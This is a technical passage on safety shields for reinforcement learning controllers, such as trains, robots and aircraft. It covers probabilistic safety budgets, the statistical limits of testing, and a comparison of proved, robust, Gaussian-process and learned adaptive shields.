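In the aircraft task, the shield must keep a manoeuvre available that avoids the other aircraft wherever it may be when the two meet. Suppose the other aircraft starts lower and 30 seconds remain. It can accelerate upwards at up to 3 metres per second squared, so the shield adds 3 × 30²/2 = 1,350 metres to its highest possible altitude. An aircraft that follows the avoidance rules never accelerates upwards from below. If the shield can establish that the other aircraft is compliant, it drops the 1,350 metres and permits a much gentler climb.

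A radio call after 5 seconds and an analysis of the aircraft's path after 10 both provide evidence of compliance. Each signal wrongly identifies one non-compliant aircraft in 10,000 as compliant, so relying on one alone would exceed the episode's safety budget of 10⁻⁷ by a factor of 1,000.

Two independent signals are both wrong with probability 10⁻⁸, so the shield can accept compliance when both indicate it. This leaves nine tenths of the budget for bounds on altitude and speed. But each signal misses one compliant aircraft in ten, so both detect a compliant aircraft in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of cases. The shield also has to wait 10 seconds for the second signal.

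Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the signals fail independently. Suppose a fault in the other aircraft's transponder misleads both signals in one encounter out of a million. The true risk is then about 10⁻⁶, ten times the budget, although each signal still meets its specification when tested alone. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describe the same difficulty with backup software. No feasible experiment can confirm, at very low failure rates, engineers' assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. A designer therefore has to argue for independence from how the signals work, for example by pointing to separate hardware and separate sources of data.

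### Raising the safety budget until something fails

Feng and colleagues repeated all the experiments with different safety budgets. The table shows two of the tasks.

| Budget per episode | Smooth tracks: return | Smooth tracks: training crashes | Aircraft: return | Aircraft: training crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 10.2 | 124.0 | 10.1 | 0 |
| 10⁻³ | 9.4 | 0.3 | 8.9 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 9.4 | 0 | 8.4 | 0 |
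| 10⁻⁷ | 9.1 | 0 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 8.6 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |

With a budget of 0.1, the theorem allows an expected 400 failures over 4,000 episodes on smooth tracks, well above the 124 crashes observed. Feng and colleagues' published training curves extend to about 6,000 episodes, which would raise the limit to 600. A budget of 10⁻³ allows 4 to 6 failures, and the three runs had one crash in total.

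These crashes are consistent with the theorem. They also make the zeros more informative, because they show that the simulated task is hard enough for a wrong bound to cause an accident and that the experiment would detect one.

The theorem gives an upper limit, and actual crashes can be far fewer. A budget of 0.1 allows 1,000 failures in the aircraft task's 10,000 training episodes, but none occurred. A wrong bound leads to a collision only if the other aircraft also flies close to the limit that the shield wrongly ruled out.

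On the hill, Feng and colleagues also tried a total budget of 1, for which the theorem guarantees nothing. The return was 6.9 instead of 7.0, and the train still did not crash, so counting crashes on this task cannot distinguish a shield with a strong guarantee from one with none.

The sweep also shows how much a smaller budget reduces the return. On smooth tracks, a budget 10,000 times smaller reduced it only from 9.4 to 8.6, as expected, because the noise margin depends only weakly on the failure probability. The aircraft's return changed more, partly because the budget determines how many signals the shield needs. The shield can accept a single signal at 10⁻³, but even two are not enough at 10⁻⁹. The reward function also adds 0.2 for every step on which the shield treats the other aircraft as compliant, so the higher returns overstate the improvement in the flight path.

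### Why zero crashes cannot confirm one in ten million

If each episode fails independently with probability p, the probability of seeing no failure in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After n episodes without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that p is below 3/n.

Three training runs of 6,000 episodes give n = 18,000 and a limit of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, which is 1,700 times the budget of 10⁻⁷. Confirming the budget by testing would take 30 million episodes without a crash, or about 4,100 years for a railway that made 20 runs a day. Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical methods would also require an exorbitant amount of testing for life-critical software in general.

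A fast simulator could run 30 million episodes, but that would not settle the question either, because the simulator draws the sensor's errors from the distribution that the shield assumes. A long simulation can reveal a mistake in the software, but not whether a real sensor's errors follow that distribution.

The proof avoids this limit by calculating the probability of failure instead of counting failures. It assumes a distribution for the sensor's errors and a set of possible behaviours for the train, and derives from them that a run fails with probability at most 10⁻⁷. The result is as reliable as these assumptions. A tester can check them one at a time, for example by measuring the brakes in the rain, which takes far less time than 4,100 years of test runs.

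Some assumptions are about rare events. With ε = 10⁻⁷, a bound from a single reading holds only if errors larger than 5.2 standard deviations are extremely rare. If the sensor glitches once in a million readings and reports a value far too low, the true risk is ten times the stated one. A calibration with 10,000 readings would miss the glitch 99 times out of 100. Averaging many readings reduces the effect of one moderate glitch, but a designer who doubts the tails of the distribution should choose a larger margin.

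The claim that the shield works with any agent also depends on the theorem. Feng and colleagues trained every agent with SAC, so their experiments show safety for one learning algorithm on four tasks. Adding five more algorithms would not prove the claim for all agents, but it would test the software better because different agents reach different states and propose different actions there.

### What the shield costs

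The shield's calculations took between 2.5 and 14.3 per cent of the training time.

| Task | Share of training time | Time per step | Readings used per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 14.3% | 2.44 ms | 0.99 |
| Train on new tracks | 2.5% | 0.38 ms | 0.07 |
| Robot and bridge | 3.8% | 0.53 ms | 0.01 |
| Aircraft | 7.2% | 1.02 ms | 0.53 |

Nearly all of this time goes into computing bounds. On the hill, inference takes 2.38 of the 2.44 milliseconds, while the monitor only evaluates one formula. The code is unoptimised Python, so optimising it could probably reduce these times considerably.

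The figures are averages, but a real controller has to meet its deadline at every step. The train on the hill computes a bound about once every 20 steps. If almost all the work falls in that one step, it takes nearly 50 milliseconds. That is fast enough for one decision per second but too slow for a drone that needs a hundred decisions per second.

The proof takes more work. The case studies generate 32 proof obligations: 7 for the shield that both train tasks share, 6 for the bridge and 19 for the aircraft. KeYmaera X proved 27 of them automatically or with a trivial hint. Of the other five, four were for the aircraft and one, which states that the invariant is preserved, was for the trains. According to Feng and colleagues, an experienced user can prove these in under an hour.

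Feng and colleagues published their code and all the proofs, which KeYmaera X can check in about two minutes on a laptop. A reviewer should also compare the list of obligations with the theorem's conditions. The printed list includes the monotonicity of the bounds but omits the monotonicity of the invariant, which the theorem also requires. The invariant's monotonicity is easy to confirm by inspection in these case studies. In the bridge example, tighter bounds can only widen the stretch of river where the robot may cross.

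Language models have since reduced the work for harder proofs. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, connected GPT-5 to KeYmaera X and gave it five problems that the prover could not solve automatically. One was a train with air brakes and realistic resistance, and another was a nuclear plant cooling system that had taken a human expert three days. GPT-5 proposed a proof, KeYmaera X reported where it failed, and GPT-5 summarised the attempt before trying again.

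This method proved all five theorems, each within eight runs and $24 of language model calls. Without the summaries, it proved only two. KeYmaera X checks every step, so a mistake by the language model cannot produce a false proof. In four of the five cases, the method also found a set of safe control choices by itself, the part of a shield that designers usually have to invent. A person still has to check that the formal model describes the real machine.

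### A checklist for judging a test

- **Log every override.** *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines the *intervention rate* as the share of visited states in which the agent proposes an action outside the safe set. The script from an earlier section, which always requests acceleration, stops its train exactly at the stopping point, so neither its crash count nor its arrival time looks suspicious. But the shield rejects 16 of its 32 requests, a rate of 50 per cent. Feng and colleagues report no such rate, so their results do not show how much of the driving the shield did. For an adaptive shield, the log should also mark each change of the bounds. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* plots the use of the fallback in every episode and marks each update of the shield, the first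 of which usually changes it most.

- **Use several kinds of agent.** A well-trained agent may stay away from the shield's limits and so never test them. Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function that does not depend on the agent's policy, so a tester can run the same shield with any agent. For the train, the tester should include the script, a random agent and one that brakes gently just before the stopping point. The last would expose the low-speed flaw in the formula for a continuous throttle, which an agent with only full braking and full acceleration can never trigger.

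- **Give the baselines equal information.** Every agent should receive the same bounds, as in the experiments of Feng and colleagues. An oracle shield should be among the baselines wherever the simulator knows the true values.

- **Search for the worst case that the model allows.** Random simulation seldom finds it. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) tests shields for agents that may misperceive their surroundings. Its shields assume only that the probability of each error lies within a known interval. The test searches these intervals for the error probabilities that make the shielded agent fail most often. If an agent fails more often than its guarantee permits in such a test, the proof or the software contains a mistake.

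- **Inject violations of the model.** These tests go beyond what the guarantee covers and measure how quickly safety is lost. Suppose the train's brakes weaken by 2.5 per cent, from 4 to 3.9 metres per second squared, just as the script's train begins its final braking from 52 metres per second. The train overshoots by nearly 9 metres, so this shield has no reserve at all. The designer could build one in by using a lower braking rate in the model. Other useful violations are a biased sensor, a late command and a slope that changes faster than the Lipschitz constant allows.

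- **Count the agents that get stuck.** A shield that blocks everything causes no crashes if the machine can safely stand still. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* therefore sorts its runs into three groups: those that fail, those that reach a state where the shield blocks every action, and those that avoid both. By a similar count, the robot with the non-adaptive shield never fell into the river, but it never crossed the bridge either.

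- **Report the number of runs and episodes.** *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* repeated each experiment 100 times, which is easier with small environments than with training runs of four to six hours. A reader who knows the number of independent episodes can divide 3 by it to find the highest failure rate that a result of zero crashes leaves plausible. For a batch of 200 runs, that rate is 1.5 per cent.

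## Adapting a shield when no proved model is available

The shield of Feng and colleagues needs a formula for the train's motion and someone who can prove properties of it. Many designers have neither, and may instead have several rival models, a simulator, a list of possible outcomes without their probabilities, or only the machine itself. Each allows a different kind of adaptive shield, and the guarantee generally weakens the less the designer knows.

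### Ruling out models one by one

Suppose the designer does not know whether the rails are dry, wet or icy, but is sure that full braking slows the train at 4, 3 or 2 metres per second squared. The designer can prove a shield safe for each case and run all three at once. Fulton and Platzer developed this method, *model update learning*, in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*. The combined shield permits an action only if the monitors of all the remaining models accept it. After each step, it discards any model inconsistent with the observed change in state.

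At 30 metres per second, with A = 4 and one second between decisions, the shield lets the train accelerate only if it has at least 176.5 metres ahead of it on dry rails, about 225 on wet rails or 321 on icy ones. Until the shield can tell which condition applies, it requires 321 metres. One second of full braking is enough to tell, because the train slows to 26 metres per second on dry rails, 27 on wet rails and 28 on icy ones. A speed of 26 therefore rules out the wet and icy models.

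An agent can look for such evidence deliberately. One version of the algorithm prioritizes actions that may rule out a model. For example, a train could brake briefly at the start of its journey, where this causes little delay.

If one of the models is correct and the sensors are exact, the shield guarantees safety whichever permitted action the agent chooses. An agent that never brakes delays the elimination of wrong models, but it cannot make the shield discard the correct one, because the correct model is consistent with every observation. The method also needs at least one action that is safe under all the remaining models. For the train, full braking meets this condition if the train starts with enough room to stop on ice.

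The method's weak point is that its list of models may not include the true one. Suppose the true braking rate is 1.5, and the train accelerates with exactly 321 metres left. A second later it is doing 34 metres per second with 289 metres to go, but it now needs 385 metres to stop. Its first second of braking contradicts all three models, but by then it cannot stop in time. Since no model remains to rule out an action, the shield then permits every action, by the definition of the method. A designer should add a fail-safe action for this case.

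To make longer lists practical, Fulton and Platzer use *verification-preserving model updates*, which change a model and its proof together. An update can, for example, fit new differential equations to data from earlier runs and then derive a matching controller. However, Feng and colleagues criticise finite families of models as too limited. A finite list cannot cover the infinitely many shapes an unmapped slope can take.

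### Estimating probabilities while the agent learns

Sometimes the designer knows which outcomes are possible but not how likely each one is. In the cliff example, "right" moves the agent one or two cells, with unknown probabilities. The possible transitions form a graph, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the designer knows this graph. The shield counts the outcomes of the agent's actions and periodically recomputes itself from the counts.

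By default, the shield permits an action if the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with an estimated probability of at least 95 per cent. If no action qualifies, it permits those within one percentage point of the safest. The experiments compare three ways of estimating the probabilities:

- MAP produces a single number. It adds nine imaginary observations of each possible outcome to the real counts. If one of ten real moves was a double step, the estimate is (1 + 9)/(10 + 18), or about 0.36. With 100 double steps in 1,000 moves, it is about 0.11.
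- PAC produces an interval for each probability from Hoeffding's inequality. It is the only one of the three with a statistical guarantee from finite data.
- LUI, the default, also produces intervals. It needs less data than PAC but offers no such guarantee.

With intervals, the shield can be *robust* and assume the worst probabilities they allow, or *optimistic* and assume the best.

A robust shield may block an acceptable action until there is enough data to show that its risk is tolerable, but collecting that data requires taking the action. In the cliff example, suppose the designer tolerates a 12 per cent risk of falling. "Right" in cell 1 has a true risk of 10 per cent, so it is acceptable, but the shield has to block it until the upper end of the confidence interval for that risk drops below 12 per cent. With four uncertain transitions and a total error probability of 0.1, Hoeffding's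 margin after n attempts is √(ln 80/(2n)). Reducing this margin to 0.02 takes about 5,500 attempts, during which the agent would fall about 550 times.

Moving right in cell 0 is safe and has the same odds of a double step, but those moves do not improve the estimates for other cells, because the estimators treat each state separately. A formula whose parameters are the same in every state avoids this problem. In the throttle model of Feng and colleagues, the same θ describes the train everywhere, so measurements taken far from the stopping point loosen the shield near it.

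The adaptive probabilistic method deals with the dilemma by letting the agent bypass the shield in 5 per cent of steps and take a random action from the full set, including actions the shield would reject. In experiments where these random actions were limited to permitted ones, the agent stopped exploring once the shield had found one acceptable route. As a result, it missed better routes in two of the five environments.

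Bypassing the shield rules out a guarantee during training. The PAC intervals are also a problem, because Hoeffding's inequality covers one calculation from a fixed number of samples, but here the agent's behaviour determines that number and the shield recalculates repeatedly. A strict guarantee would have to divide the error probability among the updates, as a safety budget does.

The table shows the final policies with the default settings, averaged over 100 repetitions.

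| Environment | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Ant passing a predator | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Field of sinkholes | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Choice between two roads | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Checkpoints near a gravity well | 8.27 | 3.9% |

Near the gravity well, an unshielded agent earned 30.35, but 99.2 per cent of its episodes were unsafe. An agent with an oracle shield, which used the true probabilities, earned 19.86, with 4.5 per cent of episodes unsafe. Safety roughly accounts for the drop from 30 to 20, and not knowing the probabilities accounts for the further drop to 8. In the aircraft environment, the failure rate exceeded the shield's 5 per cent threshold.

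The shield's lookahead also affects which of the two roads the agent takes. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but carries a risk that appears late. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road and 40.1 per cent of its episodes were unsafe. With 100 steps or more, it took the safe road.

### Preparing for every model the data allow

A designer with a simulator can resolve the dilemma by taking the risks there. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* takes this approach. Before the agent starts, the method samples every action in every state between 10 and 20,000 times in the simulator. A *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which is exact for yes-or-no outcomes, gives a range for each transition probability, and the shield assumes the worst probabilities within these ranges.

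Suppose a designer estimates from data that the probability of a double step is between 0.07 and 0.14, with a best estimate of 0.10, and tolerates a risk of up to 0.12. A shield that relied on the best estimate would let the agent go right in cell 1. The robust shield would block that move because the risk could be as high as 0.14. If the true probability is 0.13, only the robust shield keeps the risk within the limit.

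The paper proves that every policy the shield admits keeps total risk within the limit for all models in the ranges. It also proves that if the shield calculates the worst-case risk exactly, it admits every policy that stays within the limit for all those models. The first result applies to any agent that follows the shield's rules for dividing its risk allowance.

Sampling cannot prove that an event is impossible. Suppose the designer of the cliff example does not know the graph, and 1,000 attempts at "stay" produce no slip. With four states, two actions and 95 per cent confidence overall, the probability of a slip could still be as high as about 0.7 per cent. The designer must therefore know either the graph or a minimum probability for every transition that can occur. If that minimum is 1 per cent, about 710 attempts without a slip are enough to rule out a slip at the same confidence.

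The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pacman game. Shields built from best estimates often led to high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met it throughout, and their rewards approached those of a shield with the true probabilities as the number of samples grew. In one Pacman task, small samples left the probability ranges so wide that no robust shield could meet the requirement.

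These safety measurements are coarse and are much weaker evidence than the theorem. Each experiment had three random seeds, and each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, so one failure changes an evaluation's result by almost seven percentage points.

### Why a limit on each action does not limit the total

The adaptive probabilistic shield checks each decision separately and ignores risks the agent has already taken. Heck and colleagues show why this fails with a small example. An agent passes through three stages, the last of which carries an unavoidable 10 per cent risk of failure. At each of the first two, the agent may take an action that adds another 10 per cent. The designer tolerates a total risk of 20 per cent.

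If the agent takes one risky action, it fails with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which is acceptable, but a second raises the probability to 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which is too high. The shield should therefore permit the risky action at the second stage only if the agent avoided it at the first. A shield that uses only the current state cannot apply this rule.

Heck and colleagues propose an *optimistic shield* that keeps a running total of the risk the agent's actions add above the unavoidable risk. For example, suppose the unavoidable risk is 0.10 and the shield allows another 0.10 above it. The first risky action raises the lowest achievable risk to 0.19, which adds 0.09 to the total. The second would add 0.081, since the agent reaches that stage with probability 0.9. The total would then be 0.171, which exceeds the allowed 0.10, so the shield blocks the second action.

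This accounting works along a single path but can fail when chance sends the agent down different ones. In the earlier example with two equally likely states and a fatal action in each, the optimistic shield permits the fatal action in either state because it assumes that the agent would act safely in the other. An agent that takes the fatal action in whichever state it reaches is then certain to fail, although the limit is 0.5. The *pessimistic shield* assumes the worst about the other state. It is safe, but in the experiments it was as restrictive as a shield that permits no avoidable risk.

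A third design builds the shield from the agent's proposals. The shield starts by permitting only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds a proposal to the permitted choices only if even the most dangerous agent the enlarged shield would allow stays within the limit. In the two-state example, the agent gets permission for the fatal action in whichever state it first proposes it, and never in the other.

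The shield must wait until the end of the episode to add requests. If it added them immediately, it would permit the fatal action in whichever of the two states chance led to. Each decision would look acceptable on its own, but the agent would fail either way.

In a power-management task, the agent had to serve requests before a battery ran out. With a failure limit of 1 per cent, a shield that limited the risk of each action separately let a reward-seeking agent fail 47.9 per cent of the time, as often as with no shield. The shield built from requests kept failures to 1.0 per cent and permitted 79 per cent of the agent's choices, compared with 77 per cent for a shield that allowed no avoidable risk. All these designs assume known probabilities, but Heck and colleagues suggest combining them with learned models whose accuracy has a formal guarantee.

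### Learning the motion with Gaussian processes

The probability tables above suit environments with a limited number of states. For continuous motion, a designer can use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows with distance from it.

Suppose the effect of the slope typically varies by 0.5 metres per second squared, with a *length scale* of 200 metres, which describes how quickly the effect changes with distance. After one exact measurement, the standard deviation is 0.05 at 20 metres from the measured point, 0.24 at 100 metres and almost 0.5 again at 400 metres.

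*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses such a model to predict what would happen if the agent took its action and a backup controller then took over. The shield permits the action if the backup controller would be likely enough to return the system to a known safe region without an accident on the way. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over immediately. The shield calculates this probability from a formula instead of simulating many runs, so requiring a higher probability takes no extra computation.

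As in *RECREG*, each step has its own share of the total risk tolerance. The safety guarantee covers any agent because its proof requires no assumptions about the agent's policy. Goodall and Belardinelli report no safety violations and higher rewards than the comparison methods in simulated control tasks.

The designer must still supply a linear backup controller and a region in which that controller keeps the system safe forever, and must know the sensor noise and the limits on disturbances. The run must also start inside that region. The designer essentially has to understand the system around one stable point, and the Gaussian process extends the agent's freedom beyond it.

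The guarantee also depends on a well-calibrated Gaussian process, and Feng and colleagues object that the assumptions behind such methods are hard to validate. Suppose, for example, that the shield assumes a length scale of 200 metres on a track where the true value is 50. A hundred metres from the measurement, an upper bound four standard deviations above the prediction should fail about 0.003 per cent of the time, but on this track it would fail about 6 per cent of the time. Goodall and Belardinelli fit the length scale to the data, so a smooth first stretch of track could produce this mistake.

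### Learning from accidents

A designer with no model can still train a shield to recognise actions that resemble past mistakes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) describes one such shield, ADVICE, which needs only a signal that an episode has ended in an accident or that the agent has reached a goal.

The agent first runs for 1,000 episodes without a shield. ADVICE labels an action unsafe if it led directly to an accident, and safe if it reached a goal or was the first of an episode. It discards the rest as inconclusive. A neural network then learns to place similar examples close together and to separate safe ones from unsafe ones. When the agent proposes an action, ADVICE finds the action's five nearest neighbours among the examples and, by default, accepts it if at least four are safe.

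If ADVICE rejects the action, it searches for alternatives that pass the same test and picks the one with the highest estimated return. If none pass, it executes the original action, so the agent can still take an action that the shield classified as unsafe.

The labels are a poor fit for a train because only the last action before an overshoot is labelled "unsafe", although the mistake was accelerating many seconds earlier. The neural network may generalise to some earlier states, but nothing ensures that it goes back far enough.

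ADVICE also adjusts its strictness by comparing the accident rate over the last 3 episodes with the rate over the last 25. It requires one more safe neighbour if the recent rate is more than one standard deviation higher.

Bethell and colleagues tested ADVICE on a simulated car that had to reach goals, press buttons or drive in circles among obstacles. Over five runs per task, ADVICE reduced safety violations by about half compared with other methods for black-box environments. But in one set of tests with random obstacles, 50 to 58 violations still occurred per 1,000 episodes, or about one every 20 episodes.

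The main comparison covers only the episodes after the unprotected phase. Switching ADVICE on earlier avoids some of the initial accidents, but leaves it fewer examples to learn from, so it prevents fewer accidents later. Training with ADVICE took 12 to 24 hours per run, compared with 3 to 5 hours for the other methods. The car also took longer routes around obstacles and earned less reward, though doubling the time limit largely closed the gap in reward.

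A simpler shield that blocked only close matches to recorded accidents never intervened. The car's sensors produced dozens of numbers at each step, and no two steps produced nearly the same combination. A learned shield has to generalise to be useful in such an environment, and its generalisations can be wrong.

### How the agent shapes a learned shield

The agent's actions produce the data that determine which actions a learned shield permits next, and those actions produce more data. The agent can therefore affect how well the shield protects it, even without intending to.

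In the aircraft experiment with estimated probabilities, the agent visited high-reward states more often, so the shield's intervals narrowed there and those states looked safer than less familiar ones. The shield could then keep the agent on an imperfect route even though an unexplored one might have been safer. The resulting policy earned slightly more reward than the policy under the oracle shield by taking slightly more risk.

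With ADVICE, a careful agent can end up with a worse shield than a reckless one. If a car rarely crashes in its first 1,000 episodes, ADVICE has few examples of danger. Bethell and colleagues' bound on classification errors improves as the data become more varied, and the agent determines how varied they are. A new agent that drives differently may reach situations unlike any of the examples.

The rule for adjusting caution also depends on the agent's record, so a crash is less likely to make ADVICE stricter if the agent has been crashing often. One crash after 24 clean episodes makes it stricter, because the crash rate over the last three episodes is 33 per cent, which exceeds the threshold of about 24 per cent. If the agent has crashed in 5 of the last 25 episodes, the threshold is 60 per cent, so one crash in the last three episodes has no effect.

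Changing the shield also affects the agent's learning. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis train a shield and several cooperating agents at the same time. The rules therefore change while the agents are learning them, so convergence proofs for a fixed shield don't apply. In some training runs, an agent became about 10²⁰⁰ times as likely to choose one action as the next most likely one. When the shield later banned that action, the update was so large that the calculation failed.

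Melcer and colleagues solved this by limiting how far an agent's preferences can diverge. In a grid world and a cooking game, unsafe actions per episode fell to zero, but only after the shield had learned from collisions. Their method assumes that every state has a safe action, which is false for anything with momentum, such as a train.

Some adaptive shields avoid the loop. Robust shielding collects its data before the agent starts acting. In model update learning, the agent's actions affect how fast the shield learns but cannot make it reject a correct model. Feng and colleagues let the agent choose which readings to use but hide their values until it has committed to a choice.

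### Choosing a method

The table includes the proved parametric shield for comparison. The last column shows whether the guarantee holds for any agent that follows the method's rules.

| Method | What the designer supplies | What the shield learns | Guarantee | Any agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved parametric model | A formula with unknowns, a proof, the distribution of sensor noise | Bounds on the unknowns | Safe for the whole run with a chosen probability | Yes |
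| Finite set of models | Several proved models, one of them correct | Which models to discard | Certain safety | Yes |
| Robust shield | A finite safety model, sample data, the graph or a minimum probability | Ranges for the probabilities, before training | Total risk within a limit, with 95% confidence in the experiments | Yes |
| Gaussian process | A backup controller, a safe region, noise and smoothness assumptions | How the system moves | Total risk within a limit, once the model is well calibrated | Yes |
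| Probabilities estimated during training | A finite set of states and the graph | Transition probabilities | None during training | No |
| ADVICE | A signal for accidents and goals | Which actions resemble past accidents | None; about half as many violations in tests | No |

If a single accident is unacceptable, the last two methods are suitable only in a simulator or on a machine that cannot do serious harm. A small delivery robot that sometimes bumps into a padded wall could use ADVICE. For a train, a finite set of models is the right starting point if the designer can list the possible braking rates, and a parametric model is necessary if the designer knows only a range. A robust shield suits problems with a moderate number of distinct states and a trustworthy simulator. If the simulator is wrong, more samples only narrow the shield's estimates around the wrong probabilities.

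### Is a proof only as good as its model?

A common objection to proved shields is that the proof does not apply when the world differs from the model. In an earlier example, wet rails weakened the brakes and the train overshot by more than 100 metres, although every step of the proof was correct. On this view, a proof only replaces uncertainty about the agent with uncertainty about the model, whereas a shield trained on the real machine at least uses data from real rails.

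Learned shields rest on assumptions, just as shields built from a proved model do, but theirs are harder to find and test. The error bound for ADVICE, a learned shield by Bethell and colleagues, assumes normally distributed noise inside the neural network's representation and a clear gap between safe and unsafe examples. Inspecting the physical system, such as the brakes or the track, would not show whether these assumptions hold. ADVICE also relies on future situations resembling those in its first 1,000 episodes.

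A shield specification in the style of Feng and colleagues lists its assumptions, such as the limits on the slope and the distribution of the sensor's errors. Engineers can therefore check each one, for example by surveying the track, and a model monitor can check every journey for deviations from the model.

This reply has limits. A survey that measures the slope every hundred metres can miss a short dip, and a monitor detects weak brakes only when the train uses them, which may be too late. Also, no one tests an assumption that the designer never thought to write down, such as that no tree has fallen on the line.

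A learned shield may help with such omissions if it sits between the agent and the proved shield. The proved guarantee holds for any agent, so it also holds for an agent combined with a learned shield. If the learned shield came after the proved one, it could replace a safe action with an unsafe one.
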